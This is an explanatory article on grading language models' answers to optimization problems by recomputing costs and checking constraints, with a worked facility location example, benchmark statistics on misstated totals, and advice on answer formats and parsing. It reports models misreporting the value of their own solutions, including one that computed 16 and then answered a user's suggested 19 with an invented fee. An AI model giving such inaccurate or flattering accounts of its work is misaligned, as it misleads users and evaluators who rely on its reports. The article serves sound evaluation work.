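# Checking a language model's answer by recomputing it: why evaluations should not score the values a model reports about itself

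## What a model returns and what the evaluator can work out

Large language models can take a planning, scheduling or optimization problem written in ordinary prose and return an answer. The answer usually contains a solution, such as a delivery plan, a staff rota or a list of warehouses to open, and a statement about that solution, such as its total cost or an assurance that it respects every limit. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model solves such problems can ignore the statement, because a short program can calculate the true cost and check the limits from the solution and the original problem data.

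The vocabulary comes from operations research, the applied mathematics of such decisions. The choices that make up a solution are its decision variables. A constraint is a condition that a solution must satisfy, and a feasible solution satisfies all of them. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, most often a cost or a profit. A self-reported value is any number or statement that the model gives about its own solution. A recomputed value is the evaluator's own calculation of the same quantity from the decision variables and the problem data. The checker (called a "verifier" in many papers) is the program that does this calculation.

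An evaluator should check feasibility before the objective, because breaking the rules often lowers the cost. For example, a delivery plan that serves no customers costs nothing. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of large optimization problems, builds this check into the objective by adding a penalty to the cost that is zero for a feasible solution and infinite for an infeasible one. An infeasible plan then loses to any feasible one, however low its nominal cost.

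### A small facility location problem

In a facility location problem, a firm decides which facilities to open and which customers each one serves. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou et al., 2026) tests models on this and nine other kinds of problem, and the model has to produce the decisions itself, without a solver. One prompt, about a network of car dealerships, includes the rule that, because of union jurisdiction, two particular distribution centers cannot both operate. The following instance has a similar rule but is small enough to solve by hand.

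Three customers, c1, c2 and c3, have demands of 30, 20 and 40 units. Three facilities could serve them:

| Facility | Fixed cost of opening | Capacity (units) | Cost per unit served |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 100 | 80 | 2 |
| f2 | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| f3 | 90 | 70 | 1 |

Exactly one open facility serves each customer, no facility may exceed its capacity, and f2 and f3 cannot both be open. The aim is to minimize total cost.

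In symbols, let $y_j$ be 1 if facility $j$ opens and 0 if it stays closed, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if facility $j$ serves customer $i$ and 0 otherwise. These are the decision variables. Write $F_j$ for the fixed cost, $v_j$ for the cost per unit, $C_j$ for the capacity and $d_i$ for the demand. The objective is

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_j \Big( F_j y_j + v_j \sum_i d_i x_{ij} \Big)$$

and the constraints are

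- $\sum_j x_{ij} = 1$ for every customer $i$ (one facility each);
- $x_{ij} \le y_j$ for every pair (only open facilities serve anyone);
- $\sum_i d_i x_{ij} \le C_j y_j$ for every facility $j$ (capacity);
- $y_2 + y_3 \le 1$ (f2 and f3 not together).

Tso and colleagues give a similar formulation for their tasks, but theirs also limits the distance between customer and facility. It lets $x_{ij}$ be a fraction, so two facilities could share a customer.

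The lowest possible cost is 300, which one assignment of customers achieves. Total demand is 90 units, more than any single facility can hold, so at least two must open. Facilities f2 and f3 cannot both open, which leaves two cases. If f1 and f2 open, the fixed costs are 160 and every unit costs at least 2, so the total is at least 340. If f1 and f3 open, the fixed costs are 190, f3 can take at most 70 units at 1 each, and the remaining 20 cost 2 each, so the total is at least 300.

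The 300 is this instance's reference value, the number an evaluator compares a solution with. A reference value can be a proven optimum, as here, or only the best value anyone has found so far. Tso and colleagues use only proven optima. They solve each task with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, and discard it if Gurobi can't complete a proof within the time limit, which excludes the hardest instances. To include those instances, Feng and colleagues collect best known values from the literature and competition leaderboards, and run a strong solver for up to two hours where these are missing or out of date. A model that appears to beat a best known value may have made a real discovery, but if it appears to beat a proven optimum by more than rounding error, something has gone wrong.

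### Why checking is easier than solving

Three customers and three facilities allow 27 assignments, few enough to check by hand. The harder facility location instances in *FrontierCO* have 2,000 of each. If each customer is assigned to a single facility, the number of possible assignments has more than 6,600 digits. Most problems in this family are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

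A laptop can check one proposed assignment at that size in well under a second. It confirms that each of the 2,000 customers has an open facility, compares 2,000 loads with 2,000 capacities, and adds up at most 4,000 cost terms. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on the same imbalance between solving and checking across many kinds of task, uses sudoku as an example. The solver has to try many candidates against the rules, while anyone can see whether a completed grid obeys them.

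A list of decisions is enough to establish that the plan is feasible and what it costs, but not that no cheaper plan exists, which is a claim about all the plans the model did not return. Proving that claim takes a lower bound, a figure that the cost of a feasible plan cannot fall below, and finding a tight one can be as hard as solving the problem. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a traveling salesman tour through 85,900 cities. A heuristic, meaning a method with no guarantee of success, found the tour. Researchers separately proved it was the shortest by dividing the set of all possible tours into parts and showing that no part contained a shorter one. The two-case argument for the figure of 300 works the same way.

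The part that takes a lot of computation depends only on the problem, so the evaluator can do it once, in advance, and store the result as the reference value. Grading each answer then takes very little computation.

### Program checkers and certifying algorithms

People checked results without trusting whoever produced them long before there were computers. McConnell and colleagues trace this back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes the test now known as casting out nines. To test a multiplication, you replace each number, including the product, with the sum of its digits and repeat until one digit is left. You then multiply the digits for the two factors, reduce the result the same way, and check that it matches the digit for the product. For 12 × 13 = 156 the digits are 3, 4 and 3, and since 3 × 4 = 12 also reduces to 3, the result passes. The wrong answer 165 would pass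 too, so the test catches many errors but cannot confirm that a result is right.

The modern theory starts with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They asked how one could know that a program gave the right output on one particular input without first proving it correct on all inputs. Their program checker takes the input and may call the program as a subroutine as often as it needs to within reasonable time. The checker must accept with high probability if the program is right on every input, and reject with high probability if the program is wrong on the given input. If the program is right on that input but wrong elsewhere, the definition permits either verdict. Running the program a second time does not qualify as a check, because a repeat run may expose a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong output again.

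A bug led to the second line of work. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing. The underlying algorithm was correct, with a published proof, and the developers had tested their program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no edges crossing. The drawing was enough to show that the code contained a mistake, though Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who led the project, needed some days to find it.

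Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should return a justification that its user can easily check. An algorithm that does so is called a certifying algorithm, a term that Mehlhorn dates to 2003. On an input $x$ it returns the output $y$ and a witness $w$, and a separate checker accepts the triple $(x, y, w)$ only if $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$. McConnell and colleagues add two requirements that they admit are not mathematically precise: testing the witness must be trivial, and it must be easy to understand why a valid witness proves the output correct. Blum and Kannan, by contrast, allow checkers to be complicated programs that one has to assume are right. The checkers in the LEDA library were simple. The program that finds a largest possible matching in a graph (a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The planarity program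 has 900 lines, and its checker has 130.

The method is still in use, including on programs that look for errors. In *Certifying Software Verification*, a talk at a seminar on certifying algorithms, Beyer (2025) applied the scheme of output, witness and checker to software verification.

The scheme suits language models well. The checker needs no access to the program that produced the output, however complicated or unreliable that program is. Acceptance means that this output is correct for this input, though it implies nothing about the next one. McConnell and colleagues warn that the checker must work from an untouched copy of the input. Their example is a sorting program, which has failed if the ordered list it returns no longer contains the original items. A model that misreads a demand of 40 as 30 can produce a cost calculation that is consistent throughout and still wrong, so the evaluator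 has to take every demand and price from the original problem, not from the model's working.

Writing a checker also forces someone to state the problem exactly. Mehlhorn and Näher found hidden assumptions in their own specifications this way; one of their graph programs relied on every node having at least one edge. Problems stated in everyday language leave even more room for hidden assumptions. "Each customer is served by one facility" could mean exactly one or at least one, and whoever writes the checker has to choose.

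### Why the claimed total is not evidence

The total a model reports with its solution doesn't prove that the solution is correct. If the evaluator has the decision variables, the reported total is redundant, because anyone can compute it from them. An evaluator who has only the total can just compare it with the reference value, which a model may match by a lucky guess, by recalling it from training data, or through two errors that cancel. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), which deals with models that write optimization programs, likewise requires that when a task asks for decisions, those decisions satisfy the constraints and reach the required quality. Reporting the optimal value alone does not count.

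It makes more sense to treat the claim as the output and the decisions as its witness. A model can prove the claim "There is a feasible plan that costs 300" by giving such a plan. When output and witness disagree, the user in McConnell and colleagues' approach rejects both, because the program has failed somewhere and may have failed elsewhere. An evaluator measuring how well a language model makes decisions instead keeps the decisions and replaces the claim with the recomputed value, because a wrong sum doesn't make the plan any worse. Such mismatches are common enough to affect scores. Tso and colleagues found them on between 20 and 34 of 200 tasks, depending on the model.

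Here are three answers that a model might give to the small problem.

| Answer | Opens | c1 goes to | c2 goes to | c3 goes to | Claimed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | f1, f3 | f3 | f3 | f1 | 300 |
| B | f2, f3 | f3 | f2 | f3 | 280 |
| C | f1, f3 | f3 | f1 | f3 | 190 |

By the claimed totals, C wins easily and A matches the optimum exactly. The totals of B and C ought to arouse suspicion, since no feasible plan costs less than 300, but the numbers alone do not reveal whether the fault lies in the plan or in the arithmetic. Nor does A's plausible total show that A's plan is any good. To find out, the evaluator runs each answer through four steps, the same ones that Tso and colleagues use:

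1. Read the answer into decision variables, which here means the set of open facilities and one facility for each customer.
2. Check every constraint separately against those variables, and record which ones the solution satisfies and which it violates.
3. Recompute the objective from the decision variables and the original problem data, ignoring the claimed total.
4. Compare the recomputed value of a feasible solution with the reference value, and express the difference as a fraction of the reference value's size, the optimality gap.

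## How often models misstate the value of their own solutions

An evaluator who recomputes the objective can compare the true value with the one the model claimed, so counting mismatches takes almost no extra work. Tso and colleagues counted them for *ConstraintBench* in February 2026. They ran six models once on each of 200 tasks, 20 from each of ten kinds of problem.

| Model | Discrepant answers (of 200) | Share | Median error | Largest error |
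|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10% | 12.8% | 104.5% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 11% | 13.7% | 128.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 12% | 10.6% | 125.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 12% | 9.4% | 107.0% |
| o4-mini | 26 | 13% | 3.8% | 129.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 17% | 20.9% | 9,999,900% |

Altogether, 150 of the 1,200 runs ended with a discrepant figure, or one in eight.

Tso and colleagues do not state how far a claim had to be from the recomputed value to count as discrepant. A cutoff of 0.01% would include some totals that the model had merely rounded, and a cutoff of 1% would exclude most of them, so nobody can reproduce the counts exactly without knowing the cutoff. They also do not state which answers the medians cover, but these are almost certainly only the discrepant ones, because at least 83% of each model's answers were not discrepant and a median over all 200 would be close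 to zero.

The denominator of 200 includes runs in which the model returned no readable solution, usually because it had used its whole output allowance on reasoning. There were 22 such runs, 13 of them by Claude Opus 4.6. Its 20 discrepancies therefore come from 187 answers, a rate of 10.7%, which nearly eliminates its lead over GPT-5.2-pro.

The errors are of different kinds. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro assigned everything correctly but reported an objective 2.3 times the true one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's extreme errors come from portfolio problems, where the objective is a rate of return. Tso and colleagues attribute them to writing percentages where the task wanted decimals, such as 105.7 instead of 0.1057. That can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1057 is 10.57%. The reported figure is 1,000 times too high, and the largest error in the table is a factor of 100,000. The model may have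 reported the money earned on a portfolio of 1,000 or 100,000 instead of the rate, but this is a guess, and checking it would require the raw answers.

A person reading that answer would notice the error, because nobody expects a return of 10,570%. But a script that scores the claimed return would rank the portfolio above every correctly reported one.

Newer models have replaced all six, so the rates describe early 2026 and may well be lower now. The count covers only solutions that models write out directly, but programs that models write to do the optimizing can also print wrong values. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, 338 of the 4,602 programs that reported an optimal result returned an incorrect objective value.

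### Measuring the discrepancy

Let $r$ be the self-reported value and $z$ the recomputed value. The discrepancy is

$$\delta = \frac{r - z}{|z|}$$

If $z$ is zero, the evaluator can record the difference $r - z$. In the small facility location problem, one feasible plan opens f1 and f2, serves c2 from f2 and the other two customers from f1, and costs 360. If a model reports 300 for this plan, the discrepancy is −60/360, or −16.7%. The plan's optimality gap is 20% regardless of the reported value.

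The sign of a discrepancy is worth recording because it shows whether the error flatters the plan. A negative discrepancy makes a plan look better than it is if the objective is a cost, and worse if it is a profit. The *ConstraintBench* table gives only the sizes of the errors, but an understatement cannot exceed 100% when both values are positive, so the six maxima, which all exceed 100%, must be overstatements. An overstatement makes the plan look worse in a cost problem, so "flattering" is a poor general description of these errors, though the table doesn't show how many of the smaller ones were flattering.

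Other self-reports are heavily biased toward overconfidence. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested three small open models on a word game that ranks each guess by its closeness to a hidden word. With each guess, the model stated the probability that it would rank in the top 100. The game could grade 11,976 of the 12,249 reports. One model gave an average probability of 47.7% but succeeded 10.0% of the time, and across the three models the stated probability was 4.8 to 9.3 times the actual success rate. The models were overconfident at every level of stated confidence. They made these forecasts before the outcome was known, so the results don't show how often a model gets a sum wrong. But an evaluator who recorded only the size of each error would miss a bias like this.

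A single error of 9,999,900% among 200 answers raises the mean error by about 50,000 percentage points, so averages need care as well. The evaluation of *SAILOR* (2026), a system that asks questions to fill in numbers missing from an optimization problem, handles similar outliers in its objective values by capping each error at 100% before taking the mean. Because the cap hides how large the worst errors are, the evaluation also gives the share of answers within 0.01%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the benchmark value. For self-reported values, it also makes sense to list the largest errors individually, because mistakes in units show up there.

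The evaluator should also record whether each solution was feasible, because a model can make accurate claims about an infeasible plan. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and feasibility for trip plans. Its cost error is the sum of the absolute differences between each item's stated and actual cost, divided by the actual total. Errors that would cancel in the total, such as a hotel overstated by 50 and meals understated by 50, therefore still count. An agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a cost error of about 4%. Its error was slightly lower on hard requests (3.8%) than on medium ones (4.5%), but only 28% of its hard plans stayed within budget, compared with 81% of its medium plans. Some of the hard requests had deliberately tight budgets, which probably explains much of the drop.

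### What happens when the claim decides the score

A claim and the solution it describes can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Here they are for the facility location problem, using the optimal plan, which costs 300, and the plan that costs 360.

| Solution | Claim | Recomputed value | Claimed value | True gap | Gap based on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 300 | 300 | 0% | 0% |
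| Good | Wrong | 300 | 390 | 0% | 30% |
| Bad | Right | 360 | 360 | 20% | 20% |
| Bad | Wrong | 360 | 300 | 20% | 0% |

Scoring a plan by the cost the model reports gives the right score if the plan is feasible and the reported cost is correct. If the reported cost is wrong, a model can lose credit for the best possible plan or get full marks for one that costs a fifth too much.

A model can realistically produce a good plan but report the wrong number for it. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, gave models problems such as dividing a fixed amount of transmission power among radio channels. They found that models can work out what a good solution looks like, and come close to the optimum, even when their output fails on numerical precision or format. An evaluation that combines the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the calculation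 into one score can't show whether a model chose a bad plan or miscalculated.

A correctly reported cost is still misleading if the plan is infeasible. Suppose a model opens only f3, assigns all three customers to it, and reports a cost of 180. The sum is correct, but f3 can hold only 70 of the 90 units. An evaluation that scores the reported cost would rate this plan 40% better than the optimum.

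A model's wrong claim can also hide the fact that its solution breaks a constraint. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a long agent run went wrong, includes a run in which a group of agents planned a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. The lodging cost $317 a night, but the agents took $317 as the price of both nights. A verifying agent approved the budget, then rechecked the accommodation later and made the same mistake. A managing agent then corrected an unrelated sum from $357 to $257 but did not correct the lodging price. Flights came to $596 and two nights to $634, so the trip cost at least $1,230 before food or local transport. The final itinerary gave no lodging price, and the benchmark that the task came from had not run its budget test on this plan. The overspend was found only when someone applied the nightly price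 to the itinerary.

### Most claims are accurate, so does it matter?

In *ConstraintBench*, each model's reported value matched the recomputed one in 83% to 90% of its runs. One could argue that reported values are therefore accurate enough for comparing models, particularly if the errors are small or affect every model alike.

Tso and colleagues count a solution as optimal if its value is within 0.1% of the solver's. Among answers whose reported value differed from the recomputed one, the median error was between 38 and 209 times that margin, so a typical misstatement is more than enough to make an optimal solution count as a failure.

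Misstatements also affect some models more than others. Suppose one model finds the optimum on 60 of 200 tasks and misstates 17% of its totals, the highest rate in the table, while another finds it on 57 and misstates 10%, the lowest rate. If the misstatements are spread evenly over the tasks, scoring the reported totals credits the first model with about 50 optimal solutions and the second with about 51, so the weaker model ranks first. This ignores bad plans whose claimed totals happen to match the optimum, which would disturb the ranking further. Real differences between models can be smaller than in this example. On their feasible solutions, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reached on average 94.0% and 93.8% of the optimal objective. If a tenth of one model's claims made its solutions look 10% better than they were, its average would rise by about one percentage point, five times the difference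 between the two models.

Misstated values do more harm when someone uses them to choose among several answers, because the choice favors answers whose claims are wrong. If a model produces 20 plans for a problem where lower totals are better, and each claimed total has an independent 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64%. A plan with an impossibly low claimed total will beat all the others.

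Nor would tolerating these errors save much work, since the evaluator has to read the decision variables anyway to check feasibility.

### Why a model writes a total it has not computed

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, and nothing in that process forces the number after "total cost" to equal the sum of the costs before it. Several experiments suggest where the number might come from, but they used other kinds of problems, so they offer only possible explanations for the *ConstraintBench* errors.

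The model may have settled on the number in advance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple linear probe could read the final answer from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, the answer changed. Models steered to a wrong answer sometimes invented facts to support it, or wrote reasoning that did not lead to it.

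An expected number in the prompt can also move a model's total towards it. In an example from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to calculate the cost of eight apples at $2 each after the user had suggested 19. It correctly computed 16 but then answered 19, attributing the difference to a shopping bag fee that the problem never mentioned. A spending limit or target cost in an optimization prompt might have a similar effect.

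A model can write long reasoning without doing the calculation. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to write text that resembled a calculation instead of calculating correctly, and that longer reasoning sometimes reduced accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning, the model the paper discusses in most detail, is small and now old, so the effect may be weaker in current systems.

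A model can add correctly and still report a wrong total if it miscopies a price. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, describes agents that look up a price of ¥100 and then write ¥150 in the itinerary. The Fort Lauderdale lodging mistake was of this kind.

### What the claim is still good for

The value a model claims is still worth recording beside the score because it helps explain failures. If the plan is good but the claimed total is wrong, the model probably made an error in arithmetic or units. A units error is the more likely of the two when the claimed value is about 100 or 1,000 times the recomputed one. If several models' claims differ from the checker's value by the same factor on the same task, the evaluator should suspect the prompt or the checker before the models.

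Sometimes the number is part of what the user asked for. A traveler reads the budget summary as well as the itinerary, so a wrong total is a defect in the plan. Zhang and colleagues ask for itemized costs and a final budget, and use code to check whether the model added up the costs correctly. This check is one of eight equally weighted parts of their score for whether a plan is realistic, so a plan with a wrong total loses an eighth of that score. It also fails their strictest measure, which requires a plan to pass every check. The budget check measures only whether the model reports its costs accurately, and other checks cover the quality of the trip. In the shopping tasks, the agent's cart also lists a total price, but the score depends only on which products are in the cart.

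Self-reports may also help someone decide which answers to examine first, even when they are useless as probabilities. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the model with the worst-calibrated probabilities stated 75.3% on average and succeeded 12.3% of the time, but it was also the best of the three at giving higher confidence to its more promising guesses.

Tso and colleagues warn against relying on the objective values a model reports in systems where it repeatedly revises its own answer and controls when to stop. Guo and Bereyhi built a revision loop that doesn't need these reports. The model returns only its decision variables, as a list of numbers. A program checks the format and the constraints, computes the objective, and puts either the error or the true value into the next prompt. The program can also stop the loop by comparing that value with a reference optimum, which is not shown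 to the model.

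## Asking for an answer that can be checked, and reading it

An evaluator can extract the decision variables from an answer only if the answer contains them. "Open f1 and f3, total cost 300" leaves out which facility serves each customer, so the evaluator can't check the capacity limits or recompute the cost. Before writing the prompt, the evaluator should list every decision that the constraints and the objective depend on, and give each one a place in the output format.

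The schema below would be enough for the small facility location problem. It uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each field of an answer with its type.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "open_facilities": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "assignments": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
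        "properties": {
          "customer": {"type": "string"},
          "facility": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["customer", "facility"]
      }
    },
    "claimed_total_cost": {}
  },
  "required": ["open_facilities", "assignments"]
}
```

The list of open facilities is needed because the assignments name only the facilities in use. A facility that opens and serves nobody still incurs its fixed cost, and some problems require a facility to stay open. In the car dealership prompt that Tso and colleagues print, one center must keep operating because of an existing contract.

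The assignments are a list of pairs so that if the model writes a customer such as c1 twice, both entries survive parsing and the checker can detect the conflict. If the format were an object with one entry per customer, many JSON parsers, including Python's standard one, would silently keep only the second value.

The claimed total has its own field, which is not used to compute the score. The field is optional, and the empty braces in its definition allow any value, so a plan can't fail because the model omitted the total or wrote it as "$300".

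Other problems need more detail. In *ConstraintBench*'s crew assignment problems, workers divide their hours among tasks, so the checker can't test whether each task gets enough hours if the answer format records only who works on what. A format can also rule out feasible plans, possibly including the optimal one, if it allows only one facility per customer when two facilities may share a customer. To catch both mistakes, the evaluator can write the reference solution in the format and confirm that the checker returns the reference value.

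### What a required format costs

Many providers can enforce a schema through constrained decoding. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step the software blocks any token that would break the format. If this makes the plans worse, the score partly measures the effect of the format.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models mathematics, science and logic problems and compared free-text answers with answers in four formats, including JSON. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less accurate on average with a format than in free text. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. Enforcement raised the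 share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 57.3% without it and 55.7% with it. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement cannot hurt once the model has finished reasoning. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and suppose the format permits it. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$ of writing $Y^*$. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling changes the probability of the correct answer from $P(Y^*)$ to

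$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The argument holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover reasoning that the model writes inside the JSON, which can be worse than what it would have written freely. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, comes to the opposite conclusion and blames the decoder, not the request. An evaluator who depends on enforcement should therefore run a sample of tasks both ways.

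The schema's design probably matters more. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy when it answered in JSON, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that its accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's schema required separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a verified list of steps, and much of the loss came from responses that ran out of tokens. When asked for the same content in ordinary prose, the model scored 80.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and quadrupling its token budget did not remove the loss.

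Letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy in both studies. Models that reason before they answer already work this way, and Tso and colleagues combined such reasoning with structured output. But the answers in the studies of format were mostly a single number or letter, so the loss of accuracy for a plan with hundreds of assignments is unknown.

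A strict schema can also prevent errors that the model would otherwise make. Nguyen and colleagues used a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names, and allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Restrictions of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. In the facility location schema, allowing only the values f1, f2 and f3 would prevent the model from naming a facility that doesn't exist. This makes sense if the finished product will enforce the same list, but it hides errors if the evaluator wants to know whether the model keeps track of the facilities. Either way, every model in a comparison should get the same schema, enforced in the same way.

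### When the answer is only a number

Some questions invite a bare answer that leaves nothing to recompute. For example, a model asked how many trucks a firm needs may reply "7". The best remedy is to ask for the construction behind the number, which in this case is a list of what each truck would carry. The checker can then confirm that seven trucks are enough, but not that six would be too few.

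A model can also give evidence that no feasible plan exists by naming the constraints that conflict. A solver can then confirm that those constraints alone rule out every plan. For example, suppose f1 is out of service in the small problem. Facilities f2 and f3 cannot both open, and neither can hold all 90 units, so there is no feasible plan.

If the answer is a value that must satisfy a condition, the evaluator can substitute it back into the problem. For $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, substituting 3 gives 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, which proves that 3 is a solution. It doesn't prove that 3 is the only solution, and in fact 2 is also a solution.

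If an answer can't be checked by recomputing it, the evaluator has to compare it with a reference, which shows only that the two agree. Tso and colleagues list six earlier optimization benchmarks that score this way, by running the model's program and comparing its objective value with a stored one. The evaluator also has to recognize the same value written in different notation. Lee and colleagues used a symbolic algebra library for this, but it missed correct answers inside format markup, which made the formats look more harmful than they were. They switched to using a language model as the judge for the mathematics problems.

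### Reading the answer into decision variables

Even a well-specified answer may arrive with stray spaces, capital letters or missing entries, and the evaluator has to decide what to repair. A repair is harmless if every reasonable reading of the text gives the same decision variables; otherwise, the evaluator is choosing a plan for the model.

| Step | Harmless repair | Repair that changes the answer |
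|---|---|---|
| Parse the text | Remove extra spaces or the code markers around the JSON | Close the brackets of an answer that breaks off |
| Check types and required fields | Read "40" as the number 40 | Replace a missing quantity with zero |
| Match identifiers | Read "F1 " as f1 | Replace f12 with the closest known name |
| Reject unknown and duplicate entities | Drop an exact repeat of a yes-or-no assignment | Keep the last of two conflicting assignments |
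| Normalize units | Convert "25%" to 0.25 | Divide a bare 25 by 100 because it looks too large |

Closing the brackets of a truncated answer is risky because the shortened plan may still be feasible. If the model is choosing which projects to fund, a list that breaks off after the third looks like a decision to fund only three.

Type checks should also reject values that are not finite numbers. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats these as format errors in its benchmark of 43 kinds of optimization problem. NaN ("not a number") is particularly dangerous because every "greater than" comparison with it is false. A checker that reports a violation when the load is greater than the capacity will therefore pass a load of NaN.

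Ignoring letter case is safe only if no two identifiers differ by case alone. The dealership prompt gives each facility a full name as well as a short identifier, so a checker can also accept an exact full name. Models sometimes invent identifiers, and the checker should record each one as an error. If it skips the line instead, it may leave out the part of the plan that breaks a constraint.

A repeated line in an answer is harmless if it records a yes-or-no assignment, but ambiguous if it gives a quantity. If two lines each list 20 units from the same warehouse to the same customer, the total could be 20 or 40. The prompt should prevent this ambiguity, for example by allowing only one line for each pair of warehouse and customer.

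An evaluator should not fill in an assignment that is missing from the answer, even if the model's explanation suggests one. If an answer to the small problem assigns only c1 and c2, the plan is infeasible because each customer must have one facility and c3 has none. The explanation might mention serving c3 from f3, but the model may have dropped that option later, and anyone who executes the JSON plan will leave c3 without a delivery. In their bin packing tasks, Jiang and colleagues read each answer as a list of bins and count it as infeasible if an item is missing or appears twice.

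### How much the reading rule can change a score

Several studies have measured how the rule for reading answers affects scores on tasks with short answers. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, once on 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the stored text with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a specified marker gave 87.87%, because some responses put the final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59%, because it often picked up an intermediate result.

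Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five rules on five reasoning models in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Qwen3-32B scored between 15.3% and 68.4% depending on the rule. On school mathematics it scored between 3.3% and 89.6%, or up to 93.5% with a rule that also changed the prompt. On the easier test MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked first under one rule and the 14-billion one under another, both ahead of the 32-billion one.

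Differences this large are not typical. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One model scored 0.3% when its whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match, but the median gap was 1.3 points across the eight models for which the rule made a difference. A comparison can still go wrong if one model has an unusual style that the rule doesn't match. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed to find an answer in 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's responses on a science test, but found one in every response from the next larger model.

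Some evaluators add a fallback so that every response yields an answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) describes one that takes the last number in the text if nothing else matches. If a response is cut off, that number may come from the middle of a calculation. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) also uses a fallback, but reports the shares of responses that gave an answer in the requested format, needed the fallback, or yielded no answer, so readers can see how much the results depend on it.

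A language model can read the response instead. In *REST* (2025), which gives models several problems at once, this raised scores only modestly, and the evaluation kept its fixed rules. Jo and colleagues call the model again with the question, its own response and the word "Answer:". On MMLU this beat the best fixed rule by 1.2 to 5.0 points. But the second call can also complete unfinished reasoning, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that it may change an answer the model had already given. In an optimization task, it could reassign a customer to another facility. An evaluator who uses a second call to convert prose into JSON should compare a sample of the results with the original text.

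### Answers that never arrive

Tso and colleagues counted the 22 *ConstraintBench* runs without a readable answer as infeasible. The model ran out of output tokens in 18 of them, and the other four were connection failures or answers still unreadable after retries. Excluding all 22 would change the results as follows.

| Model | Runs without a readable answer | Feasible, of all 200 runs | Feasible, of readable answers |
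|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 1 | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% |

Excluding unreadable answers would move Claude Opus 4.6 from fifth place to third. Its 98 feasible plans make up 49.0% of all 200 runs but 52.4% of the 187 readable answers. The lower figure is the better one to report, because a user who needs a plan and gets none is no better off than one who gets an infeasible plan. Exclusion probably also overstates the model's performance, since it is likely to run out of tokens on the hardest tasks. But the 49.0% depends on the token limit. If all 13 missing answers had been feasible plans, the rate would have been 55.5%.

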